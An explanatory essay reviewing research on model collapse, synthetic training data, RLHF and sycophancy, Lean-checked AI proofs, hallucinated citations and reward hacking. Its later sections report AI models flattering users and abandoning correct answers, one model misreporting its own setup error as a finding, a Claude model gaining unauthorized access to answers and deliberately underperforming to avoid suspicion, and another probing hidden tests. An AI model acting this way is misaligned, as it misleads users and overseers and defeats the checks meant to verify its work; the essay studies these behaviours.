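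Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier work made the problem look too easy. It measured the difference between two distributions by ordinary straight-line distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose one model spreads its output evenly over half of 10,000 possible outcomes, and another spreads its output evenly over the other half. They never produce the same output, but the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Using a measure that treats two such models as completely different, Marchi and colleagues calculate that the ratio of human to synthetic data should grow slightly faster than $n^{5/2}$ to make the error fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of possible outcomes. Ignoring constants, that means over 100,000 human examples for each synthetic one when there are only 100 outcomes.

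No developer could follow that rule, and developers probably don't need to. The theorem guarantees stability when the ratio is high enough, but it doesn't rule out stability at lower ratios. The minimum share of human data depends on whether developers keep the old data, how they measure error, and whether they want the model to avoid collapse or to keep improving.

Marchi and colleagues also explain in a footnote that "human data" can mean any data from a fixed outside source, so their mathematics would apply equally to thermometer readings. The proofs therefore show that models need outside information, but not that they depend on people to supply it.

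### Filtering with a checker

Models that train exclusively on synthetic data can avoid collapse if something outside the model checks the data first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable under such training, which is too strong when the data is checked this way.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator had been trained on one-fiftieth as many examples. Training on only the better examples reversed this result. The checker selecting them didn't have to be very good, at least for a single round. On a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1, a score of around 0.6 was enough for the new model to outperform the generator.

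When a model is retrained on its own filtered output over many rounds, the mistakes of the checker that does the filtering matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves in a regression setting that the model moves towards whatever the checker treats as correct, which is the truth if the checker is unbiased. With a slightly biased checker, the model first improves because filtering removes random errors, then levels off or gets worse as it picks up the checker's bias.

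In one experiment with handwritten digits, a generator trained on only 500 real images produced new ones, a checker kept the most realistic 10% for each digit, and the generator retrained on those. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. When the generator retrained without the checker, image quality declined badly.

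However, the checker had learned from 60,000 real images. The generator never saw most of them, but the checker's decisions gave it information about them. Yi and colleagues ran a similar test on news summaries, in which the checker kept the synthetic summaries that best matched reference summaries. Filtering prevented collapse in the digit test, but in both tests the checker had real data that the generator lacked. A check such as running a program in Python, as in *Absolute Zero*, supplies outside information without stored human examples.

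Filtering also doesn't always work for long. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that a model trained on the same amount of reward-filtered data in every round improved at first and then declined. Increasing the amount each round made the model more resistant to this decline. This broadly fits Yi and colleagues' theory, in which random error disappears only if the filtered dataset keeps growing.

### Synthetic text in practice

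Developers rarely train models on their own raw output in a closed loop. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to three billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. To make one kind of synthetic text, a model rewrote web pages in clear English or as questions and answers. To make another, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages.

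Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Training on textbook chapters alone gave notably worse results, and some mixtures containing them showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

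A plausible reason is that a rewritten page keeps most of the facts a person put there, while a newly generated chapter depends on what the model retained from training. Kang and colleagues note that researchers working on Microsoft's Phi models have acknowledged that relying on textbook-style data may limit factual grounding and increase hallucination. Kang and colleagues' own experiments cover only one round of training on synthetic text, so they can't show what happens after many rounds.

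Synthetic text is also common after pretraining, when developers teach models to follow instructions and reason. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the related practice of training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". This forms a closed loop only if the student's output is used to train later models. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the training data for today's leading models is synthetic, so nobody outside the companies can say how close those models come to the conditions of these experiments.

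Developers also collect synthetic text by accident. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can simply filter it out of web data, because it is often hard to recognize. The fake references Yin found in scientific papers are an example of what a filter may miss. Companies still have the text they gathered before chatbots became common, so they can keep that text even if they can't clean what they collect now.

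### If fewer people write and investigate

In the experiments, someone decides how much human text goes into each round, but nobody decides this in the economy. Askitas (2025) argues in *Notes on a World with Generative AI* that models could reduce their own supply of source material by displacing the people who produce it. If newspapers replace reporters with chatbots that summarize other newspapers, there will eventually be less reporting to summarize.

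Another of Askitas's examples shows what would be missing. Volkswagen's share price crashed in September 2015 after the company admitted to cheating on emissions tests. No forecast based on past share prices could have predicted the crash, because those prices contained no trace of the cheating. Rewriting the existing articles about Volkswagen wouldn't have revealed the cheating either, because somebody had to test the cars to find it.

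Askitas offers an argument but doesn't measure how much original work has disappeared. The usual evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Activity there fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as one would expect if programmers had started asking a chatbot instead. But the site was already declining, and a count of posts doesn't show how much new knowledge was lost, since many of the missing questions may already have been answered there.

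Some of the knowledge may also have moved from public websites into private conversations with chatbots. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its fix didn't work, and then pastes in the one that did, has written the equivalent of a Stack Overflow answer, but only the chatbot's owner can learn from it. Companies with many users could have plenty of new human text even if the public supply shrank. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of people's real interactions with language models to become increasingly valuable, because generated text is polluting the data developers collect from the web.

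Programming is also an unusually easy case, because a model can often check whether code works by running it. Running code can't show what happened at a town council meeting. If no reporter attends and nobody publishes a recording or minutes, later models will have no account of the meeting to learn from.

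## Whether human feedback ties a model to the truth or to approval

Besides writing text, people judge models' answers. A rater who has looked up a date can correct a mistake in the training text, but one who hasn't can report only how convincing the answer seemed. The training procedure treats both reports the same way.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model that learns to predict raters' choices is called a reward model. It gives each answer to a prompt $x$ a score $r$, and the scores of two answers, $a$ and $b$, determine the predicted chance that a rater prefers $a$:

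$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer 1 point ahead should win 73% of the time, and one 3 points ahead should win 95% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore summarize what people choose, and an answer can earn a high score by being true but also by sounding confident.

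Developers then train the language model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the language model at the start of this stage and $\pi$ is the model in training. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the ideal solution, which is

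$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The penalty also ties the model to people, because it keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which learned mostly from human writing. The output therefore stays close to what people might write, even where the reward model would give a high score to something bizarre. This needs no further work from raters, but it protects popular misconceptions as well as well-known facts.

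### A precedent that nobody looks up

Suppose the model can answer the lawyer's question about the flooded flat in only two ways. It can confidently cite the invented case, *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, or it can answer that it knows of no precedent and suggest searching the law reports. The starting model cites the invented case 20% of the time.

The raters have a few minutes per question and don't check the law reports. An answer that cites an invented case looks more helpful than one that cites no case, so 80% of them prefer it. The reward model learns to score it $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points higher. Before training, the odds that the model invents a case are 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by $e^{1.39/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model.

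| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds after training | Share of answers citing the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | ¼ × 16 = 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | ¼ × 256 = 64 | 98% |

The training has worked as designed, since the model now gives the answer that most raters preferred. If the raters had looked up the case and 90% of them had chosen the honest answer, the same procedure with $\beta = 0.5$ would have cut the inventions from 20% to about 0.3%.

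The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model had cited the invented case once in 1,000 answers, the careless raters would have raised that to about 16 in 1,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the starting model already assigns a high probability to the right answer.

### Raters who like agreement

A model can also gain approval at the expense of accuracy by agreeing with or praising the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that feedback training had made models more convincing but not more often correct. Both studies used models that are now old.

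Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts. It became less common on the rest, so on most of the prompts these reward models steered the model towards the truth.

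Raters can favor agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favors corrections on average. Suppose they prefer an agreeing answer to nine of ten corrections, by 60 to 40 each time, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 points above each of the nine. The tenth correction is so clear that raters prefer it to the agreeing answer by 99 to 1, so it scores 4.6 points higher. The ten corrections then score about 0.1 points higher than the agreeing answer on average.

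An argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) implies that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. People can't express everything they value in a choice between two answers, and a reward model instead picks up simple features such as agreement with the user. The conclusion seems too strong, because comparisons from raters who checked would have helped in the legal example, even though more comparisons from raters who didn't check would not have.

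Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever a model agrees with a false belief. This should work if software can reliably detect agreement, but developers first have to know which beliefs are false.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

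According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update. Its release process included no test for sycophancy.

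The incident shows that users and experts can give opposite feedback, but not how much the buttons contributed, because several things changed at once.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would bring the reward closer to what Silver and Sutton want, because people's later reactions can reflect what happened when they took the advice. But someone who never finds out that the advice was wrong will stay satisfied.

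### Advice for people who were in the wrong

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal life, where there is often no fact to look up. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure appears to be the average of three results. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The second result came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the author 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models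 endorsed the act 47% of the time. The 49% therefore makes more sense as a difference in percentage points than as "1.49 times as often".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

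Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. If developers train on ratings like these, the model learns to take the user's side.

The experiments compared taking someone's side with disapproving and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may be due to the criticism. The models tested included GPT-4o, and today's rates may be lower, since most of the older findings that Queen and Zou retested have weakened or expired. Results also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models gave in to false factual claims, which ranked Gemini the most sycophantic, and a test of how models treated people who wanted advice, which ranked it the least.

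The standard in the Reddit test is also human judgement, in this case the verdict of forum strangers with no stake in the dispute. In the experiments, the person giving approval wants to have been right. So the study mainly shows that a user's approval is a poor guide to what other people would think.

### Whether feedback causes sycophancy

Two studies from October 2026 measured sycophancy at successive stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of five openly available models on multiple-choice questions. They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a user's remark moves it:

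$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the user's remark shifts its preference by at least the original gap between the two answers. Suppose a base model favors the right answer over B by 1, and "I think the answer is B" shifts it toward B by 1.2, so it switches. After fine-tuning, the gap might be 6 and the shift 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the remark moves it more than before. Counting only changed answers would make the fine-tuned model look less sycophantic.

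Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested shifted its answers towards claims in the prompt, and shifted them more when the claims came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Fine-tuning mostly preserved this ranking of sources, but made the models hold their answers much more firmly, which is consistent with the overconfidence that such training tends to produce.

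The results were different in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while the fine-tuned models gave up correct answers more often, however firmly the user objected. In the Tülu-3 family, this problem was worst after the first stage of fine-tuning, which used example answers, and training on people's preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at each stage. Preference training can't be the only cause if the behavior appears before it. Most of the rise in fake citations that Naboulsi reported had also appeared by the end of that first stage.

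Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of 30 models. They showed each one a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as the model's own, then had the user disagree. To account for verdicts that would have changed anyway, they compared the responses with those given after a neutral remark. Most of the models already gave way before fine-tuning, and later training increased or decreased this tendency, typically by about 11 percentage points.

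This seems to contradict the finding about "Are you sure?", but the studies differ in several ways. Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves, so the models weren't defending their own answers. Pretraining data is also no longer only raw web text. In OLMo-3, the extra chance of giving way to an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added material containing instructions and replies. Models may learn to give way by training on examples of assistants at work, whichever stage those examples appear in.

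Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on *which* answers a model changed when the user disagreed. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Two models built on the same base were given the verdict "wrong". When the user then said the act was acceptable, one model's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, and the other's from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai can't say which part of fine-tuning causes such differences, because the data and the training methods changed together.

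In a third October study, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether sycophancy about facts has much to do with approval. They gave four recent models false claims from various sources. The models followed an expert or a reference work more often than they followed the user. It made little difference whether the model expected the user to see its answer or only a private grader who cared about accuracy.

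On this account, the model treats what the user says as evidence but gives it too much weight. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. A model that ignores the user may therefore just be unresponsive to suggestions from any source.

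The result about the private grader is weaker evidence than it looks. If years of ratings had taught models to agree with users, they might keep agreeing even when told in a prompt that the user isn't looking. The study does show that a model can believe people too readily for reasons that have little to do with pleasing them. In human writing, people often accept what others tell them, and they are usually right to.

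### Experts, registers and written principles

Much of this evidence concerns feedback from people who couldn't check the answer or who wanted a particular one, but developers can choose their raters more carefully. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between raters who stand in for the developers, raters who give evidence about some fact, and raters who exercise authority on behalf of the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early assistant, to their own preferences, and they favored raters who agreed with them. Choosing raters for agreement is reasonable when the question is what tone a model should use, but it's a poor way to establish facts such as the right dose of a drug.

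For facts, Coyne recommends raters with relevant expertise. Adding more raters is not a substitute. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a confident falsehood misleads people so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

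The defense of expert feedback is plausible, but the GPT-4o incident is weak evidence for it because it involved a few testers' impressions of tone. The case for checking sources is stronger in theory. In the legal example, checking the law reports reversed the effect of training, and an expert who relied on memory might still have missed the fabrication. However, software could also check the sources.

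Developers can also write down principles and have a language model judge which answers follow them, a method called constitutional AI. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia see their analysis as support for such methods, because the judge need not share the raters' preference for agreement. A principle such as "correct the user's mistakes" could well reduce flattery, although models can also learn to say what an automated grader rewards. But such a principle doesn't supply facts the judge lacks, such as Adam Kalai's date of birth. Coyne points out that people still choose the principles, and that the judge learns what words like "harmful" mean from the human writing in its pretraining data.

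### When people's judgement is part of the fact

A date is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Whether a patient has an illness is also a matter of fact, and a scan or blood test may be better evidence of it than a doctor's diagnosis. For questions like these, developers can replace human judgment with a more accurate source of evidence when one exists.

Other standards depend on what people believe or value, as in Coyne's example of whether an expression is offensive. If 60% of a community find a joke offensive and 40% don't, that division is the answer. But if raters split the same way over whether a dose is safe, one of the groups is wrong. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, and in both it learns to score the majority's answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher.

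The meaning of a word depends partly on how people use it. On Cojocariu's imaginary Mars, a gauge can measure the air beyond the airlock, but "outside" changes its meaning only if the settlers use the word differently. Worden argues that conversation relies on common ground, the understanding of the world that speakers share, and that a reliable AI system would need to represent the common ground it has with its user. But a community can still misapply its own words. English speakers determine which kind of tree "elm" refers to, but they can all be wrong about whether a particular tree is an elm.

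What a user wants is also partly up to the user. If someone asks for a shorter letter and then says the new version is too short, a word count can't show that she is mistaken. A program might learn to predict such reactions very well, and developers could then ask people less often. But if it predicted that she would like the letter and she read it carefully and didn't, the prediction would be wrong. No instrument can replace people here, because it would have to measure people's own reactions.

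A thumbs-up doesn't always reflect what a person wants. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the reply that took their side, but some of them presumably also wanted to keep the friend they had quarreled with. Their rating was only evidence of whether the reply would help with that, and they might have rated it differently a month later.

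## How far checks that do not come from people make models reliable

Checks without people work best in mathematics, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what anybody wants and a program can check it, as one did for AlphaProof. By contrast, only the person who asked for a letter can say whether it is what she wanted. Looking things up and running experiments can settle many more questions than checking proofs can, but less conclusively.

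### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and much about the distribution of prime numbers depends on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so Alpöge published only code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The code has 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

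Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how confidently the step is presented.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean's kernel had accepted the proof, as had several other checkers, some written by outside programmers in different languages.

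The extra checkers guard against bugs in the kernel, which is also software. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has never seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

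None of this requires anyone to understand the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Some had Lean certificates, but people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. People do still help find proofs. Torres cites a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

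The table gives some of the year's best-known results and what checked them.

| Result in 2026 | AI system | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, a known proof rewritten in Lean (September) | An internal Anthropic model | Lean |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | OpenAI's | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude, with Alpöge | Lean and independent checkers |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (November) | Anthropic's and OpenAI's, separately | Lean |
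| Minimum spanning trees in linear time (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Khanna, Putterman and Song |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total length or cost that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable that will connect a group of towns. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song show how to find one without randomness in time proportional to the size of the network, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They carefully verified the work themselves, then simplified and clarified it. Anyone who relies on the algorithm therefore relies on their checking, just as nearly all mathematics before Lean relied on people reading the proofs.

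Expert reading of proofs is good but not perfect. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had AI agents formalize a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. They found an issue in a published argument and had to use a different one. A proof that neither experts nor Lean has checked is riskier. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has already invalidated three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

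### The lines that somebody has to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement. It can't check that the statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem himself until an Anthropic model finished first, as he told in Xena's *FLT* (2026), uses that theorem as an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that

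$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for positive whole numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \ge 3.$$

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean using "natural numbers" instead of positive integers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody will ever prove it. An error that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because people could mistake a valid proof of it for a proof of the theorem.

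Buzzard counts about 38 OpenAI theorems, out of 290 that come with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

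The amount of reading varies a lot. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. That is decent evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker than the evidence for the proof itself.

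So people still choose what Lean checks. They only have to do this once for each theorem, and reading even 5,600 lines is far less work than reading the whole formalization, which is 43 million lines long.

### HalluHard and the two parts of a citation

A lawyer can't use Lean to state her question about the flooded flat, but a model with web search can look for the answer. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how much web search helps. They assembled 950 questions requiring specialist knowledge, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions came from papers published by 2023, half with few citations and half with more than 1,000.

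Each question started a three-turn conversation. After the model replied, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the three subjects other than programming, the researchers took up to five claims from each answer and checked whether the cited work exists, with the right details, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One claim was that SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for that subject the researchers counted answers that tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

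Averaged over the four subjects, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But there is no sign that it helped GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, where the hallucination rate went from 33.5% to 35.6%, or Opus 4.5 on programming, where it went from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be chance.

The results for research questions show where it did help:

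| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A search easily confirms that a paper exists, because titles appear all over the web. But the details are often only in the full text, and the models couldn't open the PDF files they found. So a model could confirm a title and still get the contents from memory or guesswork. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which retrieved more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap between the two models. If so, Claude did better partly because it used sources it could read.

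A search would probably expose an invented case such as *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, but it would help less when a model cites a real case for a rule the judges never set.

These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure how many statements were false. Without search, the models had to cite from memory. The judge was a language model, GPT-5-mini, from the same family as one of the models it graded. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content, so the figures for unsupported content could be several points off. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

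Models also used their own earlier mistakes as sources, since those mistakes were still in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later.

In a separate test with short questions, models declined to answer more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. This resembles the case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write. A little familiarity with a subject seems riskier than none, and a model most needs to look things up when it has only a little.

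### Experiments, and a library from 1911

An experiment can test a claim that nobody has written about. But somebody has to interpret its measurements, whereas Lean reports directly whether a proof is valid.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

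The failures were real, but GPT-6 Astra was wrong about the cause. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would have revealed the mistake without a person's help. In a chemistry laboratory, a dirty flask can produce the same sort of false discovery, but each repetition may take days and use up expensive material. A system therefore can't run thousands of experiments and discard the failures, as it can with solutions to a mathematics problem.

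Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of how far a system could get without new measurements. Developers would train it only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that models can do more than rearrange what people have already said. It would also address Silver and Sutton's worry that a system trained on an earlier century's text would be stuck with that century's physics.

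Some of the checking needs no new data. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The system could calculate this extra shift from its new theory and compare it with the published figure. Checking how much the Sun bends starlight required new observations. In 1911, Einstein predicted about half as much bending as his finished theory later implied. Somebody had to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse to find out which value was right, as British astronomers did in 1919.

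Keeping every trace of later physics out of the training text would be hard, and there is much less text from before 1911 than from after it. The examiners would also know the right answer in advance. If a system proposed a new theory of gravity today, people would have to wait for observations to test it, as observations of the 1919 eclipse tested general relativity.

### How a model can pass the test and miss the point

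When developers use an automatic check as a verifiable reward, training also reinforces answers that pass for the wrong reason.

If a developer tests a program for sorting invoices by date on three lists, a program that only prints stored, sorted copies of those lists will pass. Training on such tests reinforces cheating as much as real solutions. If 2% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are real solutions and 3% only exploit the tests, then $3/(2+3) = 60\%$ of the reinforced attempts are cheating. On an easy problem, where 80% of attempts are real solutions and 3% still exploit the tests, the share is $3/(80+3)$, or under 4%. Cheating is therefore a bigger problem on hard tasks, which are also the ones people find difficult to check themselves.

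Models do exploit tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests.

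A model can also learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what the developer wanted. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wanted, this model behaves the same as one that learned the intended goal, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues did so by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish. The measure is the difference between the copies:

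$$\text{gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards finishing}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

The gap was $40 - 24 = 16$ percentage points for a version from early in the run and $87 - 9 = 78$ points for a late version. The late version followed the supposed grader in both directions, even against what it believed the leadership wanted.

The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences so that a model couldn't satisfy both. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

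These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe a product anyone could use. o3 is also old now, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. But Højmark and colleagues found the same general movement towards the grader across 14 coding tests that concerned only style, such as single or double quotation marks. When they tested an open model that had been trained to cheat, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

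Lean is hard to fool in this way because a proof covers every case, while a test with three lists covers only those three. To pass Lean's check, a model has to produce a valid proof of the intended statement, unless it finds a bug or gets to choose the statement itself. Most other checks leave a larger gap between passing and doing the task correctly.

### Whether the benefit spreads to tasks without a check

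Most of what people ask of a model has no automatic check. This would matter less if training on mathematics and code made a model more careful in general. HalluHard offers some evidence on whether it does, because reasoning at length is the main habit such training builds.

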